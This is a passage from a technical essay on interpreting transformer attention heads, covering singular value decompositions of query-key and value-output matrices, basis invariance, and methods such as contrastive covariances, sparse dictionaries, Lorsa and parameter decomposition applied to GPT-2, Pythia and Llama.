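    W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

The u_k are perpendicular unit vectors on the query side, the v_k are perpendicular unit vectors on the key side, and the singular values σ_k are positive and in decreasing order. A token whose vector has a large component along u_k gives a high score to tokens with a large component along v_k. In the decomposition of W_OV, the head reads from the attended token along v_k and writes along u_k.

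The decomposition uses only the product, so no change of head basis in GL(d_h) affects it. It also gives a standard head basis, in which the rows of W_Q are √σ_k u_k^T and the rows of W_K are √σ_k v_k^T. These factors are balanced, meaning that they have the same Gram matrix, and this matrix is diagonal with the σ_k as entries. If all the singular values differ, the only remaining freedom is to flip the signs of u_k and v_k together.

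"Dimension 2" of a head in its standard basis therefore refers to a definite part of W_QK. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest rank-k matrix to W_QK, measured by the sum of squared errors in its entries. But neither fact implies that the model uses the terms as units.

### When singular vectors miss the features

The standard basis is not unique when singular values tie. If W_QK is the identity matrix, as in the rotated head used to test modularity scores, every rotation gives an equally valid decomposition. When singular values nearly tie, a small change to the matrix can rotate the basis a lot. The singular vectors of (1.01, 0; 0, 1) lie along the coordinate axes, but those of (1.01, 0.01; 0.01, 1) are rotated 32 degrees from them. Treating directions with almost equal singular values as a single subspace is safer.

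The SVD does not depend on the head basis, but it does depend on lengths and angles in the residual stream. Normalization layers multiply each residual coordinate by a learned gain before the head reads it. An analyst can leave these gains in the token vectors or fold them into the weights, and the head computes the same function either way. If W_QK = (2, 0; 0, 1) and the gains are 1 and 2, folding them in gives (2, 0; 0, 4), which moves the top singular direction from the first residual coordinate to the second.

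Perpendicularity causes the most serious problem, because nothing forces a head's features to be perpendicular. Suppose a head matches query feature a to key feature b, and query feature c to key feature d:

    W_QK = a b^T + c d^T = (1, 0.6; 0, 0.8)
    a = (1, 0),  c = (0.6, 0.8),  b = (1, 0),  d = (0, 1)

The singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. The top left singular vector is (0.89, 0.45), which lies exactly halfway between a and c, about 27 degrees from each. The top right singular vector lies halfway between b and d, even though those two features are perpendicular. The table shows each term's score for each pair of features, before division by √2.

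| Term | a to b | a to d | c to b | c to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole W_QK | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| a b^T | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| c d^T | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Top singular term | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second singular term | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The top singular term gives every pair the same score. When attention is split between a token with feature b and a token with feature d, the softmax cancels this term, so the smaller singular term alone determines the split. If an analyst kept only the top term, the two tokens would get equal attention.

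The two feature pairs also correspond to a head basis, in which the rows of W_Q are a and c and the rows of W_K are b and d. W_QK does not distinguish that basis from any other, so recovering the features requires a further assumption or data about what passes through the head.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, give a reason why singular vectors might match features anyway. Among all rank-one matrices of a fixed norm, the one that gives the highest score to a pair of vectors x and y is proportional to x y^T. Training might therefore build one such term for each pair of vectors the head needs to match. If the vectors on each side are perpendicular, the singular vectors should line up with them. If they are only nearly perpendicular, Franco and Crovella expect each feature to spread over a few singular vectors. In their account, this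 lets a head respond to more features than it has dimensions. Even with perpendicular features, equally strong pairs would have equal singular values, so the decomposition would not single out those features.

### Singular directions in GPT-2

Most of the evidence comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work identified the GPT-2 heads that matter for this task, including "name movers", which attend to the right name and copy it. Researchers write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, counting both from zero.

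Franco and Crovella ran GPT-2 small on 256 of these prompts. For every head that put more than half its attention on a single source token other than the first, they split the score into its 64 singular terms. They then discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. The signal usually contained 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three. The number of terms also fitted the known roles of some heads. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one term, while head 3.0, which looks for duplicate tokens, used many. The signal also contained few terms on 256 snippets of unrelated text.

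The low counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the selection rule tends to produce them. If we draw 64 independent normal numbers with mean zero and their total happens to be positive, the same rule typically keeps about three. Active heads have unusually high scores, so this isn't an exact baseline, but it shows that a short list of terms isn't enough evidence that the singular basis is special. The natural comparison would be to apply the rule to the same heads in random balanced bases.

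Franco and Crovella's interventions provide better evidence. They took the component that an earlier head writes along a later head's selected directions and subtracted it from the residual stream. Performance fell for almost every connection they tested, and it rose when they added the component. The edits were small, and the cosine similarity between the old and new residual vectors usually stayed above 0.999. As a control, they edited an equal number of singular directions that the head was not using. This comparison shows that the selected directions matter more than the unselected ones, but it doesn't test singular directions against other ways of splitting the same head.

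Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, learned which singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They decomposed W_QK, W_OV and the feed-forward weights into singular terms and multiplied each term by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. For W_OV, they replaced whatever a mask removed with activity from an altered prompt. For W_QK, they removed the masked part without replacing it, because a second set of scores would go through the same softmax and interfere with the first.

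The table gives their results on IOI, on completing a year range with a later year, and on choosing between "he" and "she". KL divergence measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero when they are identical. Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the two models give the same answer.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
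|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The model does well on pronouns with very few directions, but an exact match of 0.33 on the year task is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that pruning had minimal impact. Ahmad and colleagues say the learned selection beat both random directions and those with the largest singular values, though they don't tabulate the comparison. Both alternatives use directions from the same singular basis as the learned selection.

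Head 9.6 is their main example of a head with several functions. Three of its query-key directions had substantial masks:

- Direction 1 gives the first token of the text a score 20 to 25 times larger than that of later tokens.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions, with average scores of +3.52 for words like "Kevin" and −4.44 for words like "gave".
- Direction 28 responds strongly to names, especially at their first mention.

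The last label is only approximate, because the word "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85 on direction 28, above the 2.07 for the second mention of "Kevin". Each label describes how one term scores tokens, but the head's attention depends on all the terms combined.

To include the query and key biases, both papers append a constant 1 to each token vector and decompose an enlarged matrix. This matrix is unchanged under GL(d_h), since the biases change along with the weights. But the key bias has no effect on what a head computes in GPT-2, so two heads that compute the same function can have different key biases and therefore different singular vectors. Setting the key bias to zero before the decomposition would solve this.

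Ahmad and colleagues also tested value-output directions on the pronoun task. They replaced the strength of the signal along gender-associated directions with its average value on prompts of the other gender. This flipped 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values as well raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying the singular values by five flipped every prediction. Of these results, the one without amplification is the best evidence of how the model normally works, because amplifying a direction that writes "she" should eventually produce "she" even if the model rarely relies on that direction.

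One direction in head 11.7 shows that a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its function. Its singular value of 22.07 is the largest of those listed, and it promotes words such as "her" and "herself". But its strength is almost the same on "he" and "she" prompts (0.755 and 0.774), so it can't help the model choose between them, and its learned mask was close to zero.

### One prompt at a time

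Averaging over many prompts can hide that a head uses different terms on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace each prompt separately in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, starts with a head attending to a particular token. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto each singular direction of the head. Each component-direction pair is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them one by one until that weight falls below a threshold. It repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced those signals.

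ACC++ found smaller IOI circuits than an older version of the method, which chose components and directions separately and approximated the softmax with a linear function. The average circuit shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 and 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B, and from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 and 154 in GPT-2 small. Most signals used a single singular direction, partly because ACC++ scores every direction separately and stops as soon as the attention has dropped far enough.

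To test whether the signals mean anything to people, Franco and colleagues asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. To pass, a description only had to fit those texts better than it fitted random texts. After a correction for the number of tests, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Gemma and Pythia use RoPE, which gives a head a different query-key matrix for each offset between query and key. Franco and colleagues move the position-dependent rotation into the token vectors, so they can decompose a single W_QK per head. No change of basis that RoPE permits alters this matrix. But a fixed singular vector then corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each position, so the direction a head reads is harder to interpret than in GPT-2.

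Their most useful finding for splitting heads is that GPT-2's circuits for IOI prompts fell into two clean clusters, depending on whether the indirect object came first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). Head 9.9, a name mover, appeared in both clusters, but the combined signals it received at the final token had a negative cosine similarity between them. The circuit marked the indirect object as the second item in a pair when it came second, and relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by surface wording instead.

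The decomposition of W_QK is the same for every prompt, but the terms that contribute most to the attention score can change completely when two names in the prompt swap places. A claim that "this term finds the indirect object" therefore needs to specify the prompts it applies to.

### Contrastive covariances

Instead of starting with the weights, one can start with a feature and ask where a head compares it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect pairs of queries and keys in which the feature matches, and pairs in which it doesn't. Everything else should be the same in both groups. They average the matrix q k^T over each group and subtract:

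    ΔC = E[q k^T | match] − E[q k^T | no match]

Interactions unrelated to the feature are equally common in both groups, so they cancel. ΔC is a small d_h by d_h matrix. Its left singular vectors give the part of query space that contains the feature, and its right singular vectors do the same for key space. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's dimension by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of squares.

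The first tests of the method used single heads trained to find a token that matches two hidden variables. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head represented the variables in overlapping directions and the estimates failed. The heads also split individual variables into independent components, which the method did not separate. ΔC finds the subspace of whatever feature the experimenter defines, which may not be a unit the head uses.

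Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up one dimension. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that lay in this five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. Swapping the parts in a random five-dimensional subspace moved far less.

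They also studied heads used to answer questions such as which box contains the jam. The feature that encodes the order of the items usually took up two or three dimensions, and the feature that encodes the item's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. For the order feature, the test prompts were about items not used to compute ΔC, which makes it less likely that the subspace merely reflects particular words.

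**Does the head basis matter?** A change of head basis replaces q with M^-T q and k with M k, so

    ΔC → M^-T ΔC M^T

This transformation preserves the exact rank, eigenvalues and trace of ΔC for every M in GL(d_h). The trace equals the difference in the average dot product q^T k between matching and non-matching pairs. But the singular values and the angles between singular vectors stay the same only if M is a rotation or reflection. The method relies on both, so its output is unchanged only for M in O(d_h).

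A stretch can change how many dimensions the 99% rule gives. Suppose ΔC = (1, 0.5; 0, 0.5). The larger singular value accounts for 87% of the sum of squares, so the rule gives two dimensions. Multiplying the second key coordinate by ten and dividing the second query coordinate by ten leaves the head's function unchanged, but ΔC becomes (1, 5; 0, 0.5). The larger singular value then accounts for 99.96%, and the rule gives one dimension.

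The swaps have the same limitation. They replace the perpendicular projection of a key onto a subspace, and a stretch changes which vectors are perpendicular. Editing the stored keys does shift the attention, but "the part of the key that contains the category" is a different part after a stretch. A stretch also changes the result when Lee and colleagues divide a score between the order and identity features. If the two subspaces overlap, the result also depends on which feature they project out first.

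In a plain head, one could balance W_Q and W_K before computing ΔC. The basis would then be arbitrary only up to rotation, which the method handles correctly. In Llama, RoPE leaves one arbitrary stretch per coordinate pair, so equalizing the norms of the query and key weights for each pair would be enough. Comparing the results before and after balancing would show how much the stored basis affects the reported dimensions.

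### Sparse dictionaries for queries and keys

Contrastive covariances require someone to name the feature in advance. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to learn the features from data. For each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, they trained one small network for queries and another for keys. Each network takes the normalized residual stream as input, activates a few of its 2,400 features, and combines those features' output vectors into queries or keys for all 12 heads.

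The training objective compares attention patterns instead of the queries and keys themselves. Much of the variation in scores concerns tokens that get almost no attention, and Wynrow and Sharkey did not want the dictionaries to use capacity on it. But this objective leaves the head basis free, because the learned queries and keys could all be rotated together and still give the right patterns. To prevent such rotations, and to stabilize early training, they added two losses. One trains the learned keys to reproduce the original attention pattern when paired with the model's original queries, and the other trains the learned queries to do the same with the original keys.

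After training, the dot product of a query feature's output vector and a key feature's output vector measures how much that pair contributes to a head's score. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, there are about 69 million of these dot products. Wynrow and Sharkey learned a mask that removed more than 99.9% of them and kept the attention patterns accurate. Features that never activate, which made up 80% to 95% of each dictionary, partly inflate this figure. The mask removed 80% to 90% of the dot products between live features. Layer 10 ended with 270 live query features and 466 live key features.

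In heads 10.0 and 10.7, the strongest pair of query and key features on IOI prompts included a key feature that responds to names. Another query feature, active on titles that usually precede a name, also attended to that key feature. The two query features affected head 10.0 to different degrees, which suggests that moving names may consist of several distinct tasks. Many other features remained hard to interpret, and Wynrow and Sharkey think their dictionaries could probably have been trained better.

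The objective is unchanged under all of GL(d_h). If we change the model's head basis by an invertible matrix M, we can multiply the output vectors of the key features by M and those of the query features by M^-T, which keeps all three attention patterns the same. The sparsity penalty doesn't change, because the networks still receive the same residual stream and activate the same features. The table of feature-pair contributions also stays the same, because M cancels from every dot product. For the same reason, the table would be meaningful even without the two added losses. Those losses keep each dictionary in the same basis as the model, so that one can use the learned keys with the original queries.

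Fixing the lengths of the output vectors, a common step in training dictionaries, would reduce the invariance to O(d_h). Training also starts from random weights, and optimizers such as Adam depend on the choice of axes, so two runs on the same model in different head bases could find different dictionaries, just as two runs with different random seeds could. The output of a single run is therefore not strictly invariant even under O(d_h).

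Before masking, the contributions for one head form a matrix of rank at most 64. Deleting individual entries can raise the rank, so the masked matrix may no longer correspond to any head of the original size. The SVD splits W_QK exactly, whereas the masked version is best understood as an approximate description of the attention pattern.

### What would show that a subcircuit is real?

Removing a real subcircuit should have a specific effect. On the value-output side, deleting a term leaves the rest of the head's output unchanged, so the term's effect can be measured on its own. On the query-key side, deleting a term also changes how much attention every other token gets, so the log of the attention ratio between two tokens is a better measure than the attention weight. Later layers can compensate for a deletion, so it is useful to edit the input of one head alone as well as the signal that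 all later components receive.

Random subspaces are a weak control for deletion, because most directions in a head contribute little on a given task. Lee and colleagues also found that random swaps become more effective as the swapped part approaches the size of the whole head. A harder test would apply the random-basis test for modularity to subcircuits. It would split the head in many random balanced bases and choose the best terms in each by the rule that chose the original terms. If deleting those terms is just as specific, the result gives no reason to prefer the original terms as the head's parts.

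Agreement between methods is more convincing when the methods make different assumptions. Several SVD studies of GPT-2 can agree simply because they all start from the same perpendicular directions. Ahmad and colleagues found a direction in head 10.0 that favors names and places. Wynrow and Sharkey, using dictionaries whose directions need not be perpendicular, also found a name feature for that head. But earlier work had already labelled head 10.0 a name mover, so any reasonable split should contain a name feature. A stronger test would compute a contrastive covariance for names in head 9.6, in a balanced basis, and check whether it picks out direction 28.

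A subcircuit should also keep its function on new data. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a label can fail this test, although it covers whole heads. Using prompts that stated something false, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, earlier researchers had concluded that certain heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B help the model answer correctly by suppressing false statements. When Campregher and colleagues used prompts that stated the correct fact, the heads suppressed that too. The heads apparently suppress copying in general, which the earlier prompts could not reveal because they only stated falsehoods.

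The same could easily happen with a singular direction labelled from IOI prompts alone. Swapping the order of the names, changing the wording and running the model on ordinary text would each test a different part of the label. For contrastive covariances and dictionaries, one should also recompute the terms on separate samples, since their directions come from the data. If the subspaces change substantially between samples, later tests on those terms provide little evidence about the head.

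## Is the head itself the right unit?

The function a layer computes determines how the layer divides into heads, but not the coordinates inside each head. With generic weights, one can reorder the heads of a plain attention layer without changing that function, but not mix them. This doesn't settle whether each head does one job, because a single operation can be split across two heads even when the boundary between them is exact. Recent attempts to learn the units of attention from data have found many units that draw on several heads.

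### Why a rotation can't cross the boundary

The freedom in the head basis does not extend to the whole layer. Software usually stores the queries of all the heads in a layer as one long vector, and the keys as another, but each head computes a dot product over its own block of coordinates and applies its own softmax to the scores. Rotating both long vectors in the same way preserves their dot product, which is the sum of the heads' scores. If the rotation mixes blocks, it preserves only that sum and not each head's scores.

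In a small example, two heads have one internal dimension each. We write each query or key as a pair, with head 1's entry first and head 2's second. The query is (2, 2), and two source tokens a and b have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). We then rotate all three vectors by 45 degrees.

| | Head 1: scores of a and b | Head 1: attention on a | Head 2: scores of a and b | Head 2: attention on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
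| Original | 2 and 0 | 88% | 0 and 2 | 12% |
| After the rotation | 0 and 0 | 50% | 2 and 2 | 50% |

Each token's scores still add up to 2 across the heads, but the heads no longer distinguish between the tokens.

Values don't pass through a softmax, so we can write down exactly what mixing them does. If we mix the value coordinates of two heads and make the inverse change to their output matrices, the sum of the two value-output products stays the same. The only effect is to move some matrix E from one product to the other:

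    W_OV^1 → W_OV^1 + E,   W_OV^2 → W_OV^2 − E

The output of the layer at position i then changes by

    Σ_j (A^1_ij − A^2_ij) E x_j

where A^1 and A^2 are the attention patterns of the two heads.

### Heads that attend to the same tokens

If the two patterns are equal on every input, this change is zero for every E. The heads can then exchange value-output terms freely, as long as neither product exceeds rank d_h. Theus and colleagues use a special case of this freedom when they split one head into two that share its W_OV. For two GPT-2 heads with equal patterns, the number of free directions on the value-output side doubles from 2 × 64² = 8,192 to 128² = 16,384. The pair amounts to one head with 128 value dimensions, and any split that assigns 64 of them to each head is arbitrary.

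Trained heads are unlikely to have exactly equal patterns, but some may come close on ordinary text. Let δ be the share of attention that two heads place differently at a given position. The output there changes by at most δ times the largest distance between E x_j and E x_m over all pairs of source tokens j and m. If both heads put at least 99% of their attention on the previous token, δ is at most 0.01.

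An analyst might report that one of these heads carries the identity of the previous word and the other carries its part of speech. The model's behavior on that text would hardly change if these roles were swapped. Only inputs on which the two heads attend differently determine which head a value-output term belongs to.

Query-key terms can't be exchanged this way, because moving a term of the score from one head to another changes both heads' attention patterns, unless the term gives every source token the same score.

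### One operation in several heads

Neural networks can represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons for different features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attention heads work in a similar way. In this hypothesis, called attention superposition, a layer performs many elementary operations that each move one kind of information between certain tokens. Several heads may share one operation, and one head may take part in several operations.

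A small example shows how the attention patterns of single heads could mislead. Let u be a direction in the residual stream. Head 1 splits its attention equally between a name and a verb, and its value-output product turns either token into 2u. Head 2 attends only to the verb and turns it into −u. The name contributes u to the output, while the verb's contributions, u through head 1 and −u through head 2, cancel. The layer therefore moves information only from the name, although neither head's attention pattern singles out the name.

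He et al. cite several earlier findings in support. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also copy words and help with acronyms. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic constructed a case in which two heads carry out five known operations. This shows that attention superposition is possible, but not that it is common in trained models.

Also in 2024, two groups, led by Zhengfu He and Connor Kissane respectively, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Before the autoencoder applies its threshold, a feature's activation is a linear function of the heads' outputs, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each head. Both groups found features to which several heads contribute.

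That result fits the hypothesis, but it also has a simpler explanation. The autoencoder models the heads' outputs, not how they attend. If one head writes "male" when it copies a name and another writes "male" when it finds a pronoun, both contribute to the same feature through unrelated operations.

### Low-rank sparse attention

To model the attention patterns as well, He and colleagues trained a replacement for the whole attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head has only one value dimension, so it reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction. A layer has thousands of these heads, but only the most active ones contribute at each token. Training minimizes the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's.

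In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 of them are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 are active per token. Some of the learned heads have narrow roles. For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama bring the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

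The query-key side is coarser because Lorsa heads share their query and key matrices in groups, which leaves 96 separate attention patterns per layer in Pythia. When the researchers gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, the reconstruction became much worse. So an operation may need many dimensions to find the right token even if it moves only one dimension of information. Induction, for example, has to match whichever token came before.

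Lorsa avoids the original model's arbitrary head basis because it takes the residual stream as input and is trained to match the layer's output. Changing the head basis changes neither the residual stream nor the layer's output.

**How many units span several heads?** The researchers expressed each Lorsa head's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs and averaged the contributions over more than a million tokens. They then counted the fewest original heads that together supply more than 90% of it. For Pythia-160M, the approximate distribution is:

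| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units span several heads. The paper's main text cites the same analysis but gives the share as about 25%. The lower figure would fit a definition that requires three or more heads, but the main text doesn't give a definition.

Both figures depend on the criterion. A Lorsa head that gets 89% of its output from one original head counts as spanning two. A Lorsa head that matches one original head on half of its tokens and a different one on the rest also counts, even if it never combines the two on the same token.

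Half of the units do fit inside one original head, even though the training loss doesn't refer to the original heads. Another comparison also suggests that the original attention patterns are fairly good units. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its query and key weights were trained from a random start, and 12.4% when they were fixed at their original values. Since the original patterns could reproduce the layer exactly with no limit on the number of active units, this small gap suggests that new patterns help only modestly in describing the layer with few active units.

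To check whether Lorsa heads are interpretable, the researchers had GPT-4o write explanations of them and then predict their behavior from those explanations. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoders in Pythia, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three. So Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as autoencoder features. It is less certain that the original model uses the same units, because the researchers' causal tests removed the outputs of Lorsa heads, which are part of the replacement rather than the original model.

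### Decomposing the weights of all heads together

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* works with the original weights instead of a replacement layer. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits the stacked W_Q matrices of all the heads into rank-one components u v^T, and does the same with the other weight matrices. In each W_Q component, v is a single residual-stream direction that all the heads read, while u contains a separate piece u^h for each head.

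A second network estimates each component's importance at each token on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method weakens the unimportant components by random or adversarially chosen amounts and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. Other penalties keep the number of important components low.

The researchers decomposed a language model with four layers, six heads per layer, 67 million parameters and RoPE. Of nearly 39,000 available components, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. In layer 1 (the second layer), 15 query components and 48 key components were in use.

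Most of the query and key components in that layer had a nonzero norm in every head. The paper calls this weak evidence that they perform computations across heads. It is very weak evidence, because exact zeros would be surprising when no term in the loss penalizes a component for having weights in many heads.

The penalties even favor components that span heads. Suppose all six heads read from the same direction at the same tokens. A single component covering them all would be penalized as one important component per token, while six separate components would be penalized as six. A component can therefore span heads because they read the same input at the same tokens, whether or not they work together.

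The paper's best evidence comes from ablations that affect attention to recent tokens. Head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend there. Removing query component 316 strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other query component had no visible effect on the average pattern. Removing only the interaction between query component 316 and key component 329 also eliminated this attention.

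This shows that the component matters in several heads, but these heads may work separately. The two components are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they probably act much like the query and key biases that, with RoPE, make a head favor certain distances. Several heads with different distance preferences could all read the same nearly constant direction, and the penalties would merge them into one component.

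The heads also use this query component differently. Key component 119 responds to punctuation and line breaks, and its interaction with query component 316 draws attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 attends to ones much further back. So the component determines what kind of token the heads attend to, but the distance depends on the head.

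Other components are concentrated in fewer heads. Query component 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", mostly after "it" or "there". Its weights are largest in head 3, second largest in head 5, and negligible in the others. Its interactions with the key components for "it" and "there" are also strongest in those two heads.

The heads that share the attention to recent tokens seem to move different information. The subspaces from which they read their values are about as similar as random subspaces, or slightly less similar. If the heads had equal attention patterns, the way this information is divided among them would be arbitrary. Their patterns differ enough here that the division is partly determined by the function the heads compute together.

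When the researchers kept only components with an importance above 0.1, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original model had reached after about 11% of its pretraining compute. They also ran an adversarial search for harmful combinations of unimportant components. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some sets of supposedly unimportant components therefore changes the output drastically.

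It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to the attention output matrix of one layer in Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different one, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 22% of the time for VPD's components, compared with 20% by chance and 57% for components from their own method. This result covers only one matrix and comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, but it means that VPD's evidence for components that span heads comes from one small model.

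### Does the decomposition depend on the head basis?

Changing the basis of head h by M multiplies the head's piece of each query component by M^-T and its piece of each key component by M. The read directions v stay the same, and every component still has rank one. So any decomposition of the stacked weights has an exact counterpart in every head basis.

The contribution of a query component and a key component to the score in head h, before the division by √d_h, is

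    (v_Q^T x_i) · (u_Q^h)^T R(j − i) u_K^h · (v_K^T x_j)

M cancels from the middle factor for every change that RoPE permits. Claims about which heads a pair of components affects can safely be based on this quantity, but not on the norm of u^h.

Suppose a query component has the pieces (1, 0) in head 1 and (0.1, 0) in head 2, and a key component has (0.1, 0) in head 1 and (1, 0) in head 2. At offset zero, the two components interact with strength 0.1 in both heads, yet 99% of the query component's squared norm lies in head 1. If we multiply the queries of head 2 by ten and divide its keys by ten, each component has the same norm in both heads, and the model's outputs don't change.

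*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares heads using these interaction strengths, after standardizing them within each head. It argues that differences in scale are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax. The softmax cancels a constant added to every score, but doubling the scores squares the ratio of attention between any two tokens. The standardized values therefore show which pairs of components matter most within one head, but not how strongly the same pair acts in different heads.

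The training procedure depends partly on the basis. In the table, "all changes" means every change of head basis that a RoPE model allows.

| Part of the training | Unchanged under | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial reconstruction losses | All changes | They compare the model's final predictions |
| Penalties on how many components are important, and how often | All changes, if the importance values stay the same | They use only those values |
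| Importance values | Rotations only | One input to the second network is the stacked vector of averaged values, rescaled to a fixed length |
| Penalty on the part of the weights that the components leave out | Rotations only | It is a sum of squared weights |
| Updates with Adam | Neither rotations nor stretches in general | Adam treats each entry separately |

For the importance values, rotating the second network's input weights can compensate exactly for a rotation of the values. This doesn't generally work for a stretch, because stretching the values changes the length by which the network divides its input. The last row assumes that the method trains with Adam, as Cao and colleagues did, following the original implementation.

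Two copies of a model that compute the same function could therefore be decomposed differently, as with the learned dictionaries for queries and keys. The difference may be small, because the main losses are invariant. One could measure it by rescaling some heads, repeating the decomposition and matching the read directions, with reruns under new random seeds as a baseline.

Cao and colleagues' method is more exposed to this problem. It switches each component on when a learned feature of the residual stream is active, and it trains the components to reproduce the output of each weight matrix directly. The output of W_O lies in the residual stream, so its reconstruction loss is the same in every head basis. The stacked queries, keys and values lie in head space, so their loss is unchanged only under rotations. Multiplying one head's queries by ten and dividing its keys by ten makes the squared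 errors in its queries count 100 times as much. The query decomposition would then use more of its components for that head, although the head's role in the model hasn't changed.

### Heads with one clear job

Some heads fit a single description. An induction head, for example, continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, the head attends from a new "Harry" to the old "Potter" and raises the probability of "Potter". Removing such heads makes the model substantially worse at continuing repeated sequences.

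Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the heads known from the indirect object task. In head 5.5, an induction head, they found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights removed the induction pattern on a prompt about Mary and John. In head 8.6, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, deleting another query-key pair greatly reduced attention to that name.

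The match with the known roles is only approximate. A head that continues repeated sequences has to distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary", but the pair in head 5.5 responds to names in general. Cao and his coauthors acknowledge this and suggest that more components per matrix might separate the names. The full analysis also uses only one prompt.

Finding these roles doesn't show that the output components stay within one head. The paper assigns an output component to a head if at least 25% of the squared norm of its read direction lies in that head. This is three times an equal share among 12 heads, but the same component could still be assigned to as many as four heads. The share also depends on the head basis. If we multiply a head's values by ten and divide its output matrix by ten, a component's share in that head drops from 25% to 0.3%. A better measure is each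 head's contribution to the component's activation on real text, because a change of basis doesn't affect that contribution.

Both views of heads can be partly right, as induction in Pythia-160M shows. He et al. measured each head's contribution to induction, and head 5.0 had by far the highest score at 4.00, compared with 0.89 for the next highest, head 4.6, and 0.62 for head 5.7. But a Lorsa head that handles induction only for the word "you" gets its output about equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7.

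One could test whether these two heads share an operation by running the original model on texts that repeat phrases such as "thank you" and deleting this Lorsa head's output direction from head 5.0 alone, from head 5.7 alone, and from both. If they do, each single deletion should weaken the prediction of "you" in the same contexts, and deleting both should weaken it further. If each deletion matters in different contexts, the heads perform separate operations that happen to write in the same direction.

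## How can two heads in the same model be compared?

An analyst can't directly compare the stored query and key matrices of two heads, because each head has its own arbitrary basis. The analyst can instead compare quantities that don't depend on either head's basis, or first rotate one head's basis to match the other's.

### Why raw cosine similarity fails

The cosine similarity of two key matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. If two copies of a head with two dimensions both have the identity matrix as W_Q and W_K, rotating the basis of the second copy by an angle t doesn't change the function it computes. But the cosine between the two key matrices becomes cos t, which is 1 before the rotation, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 at 180 degrees.

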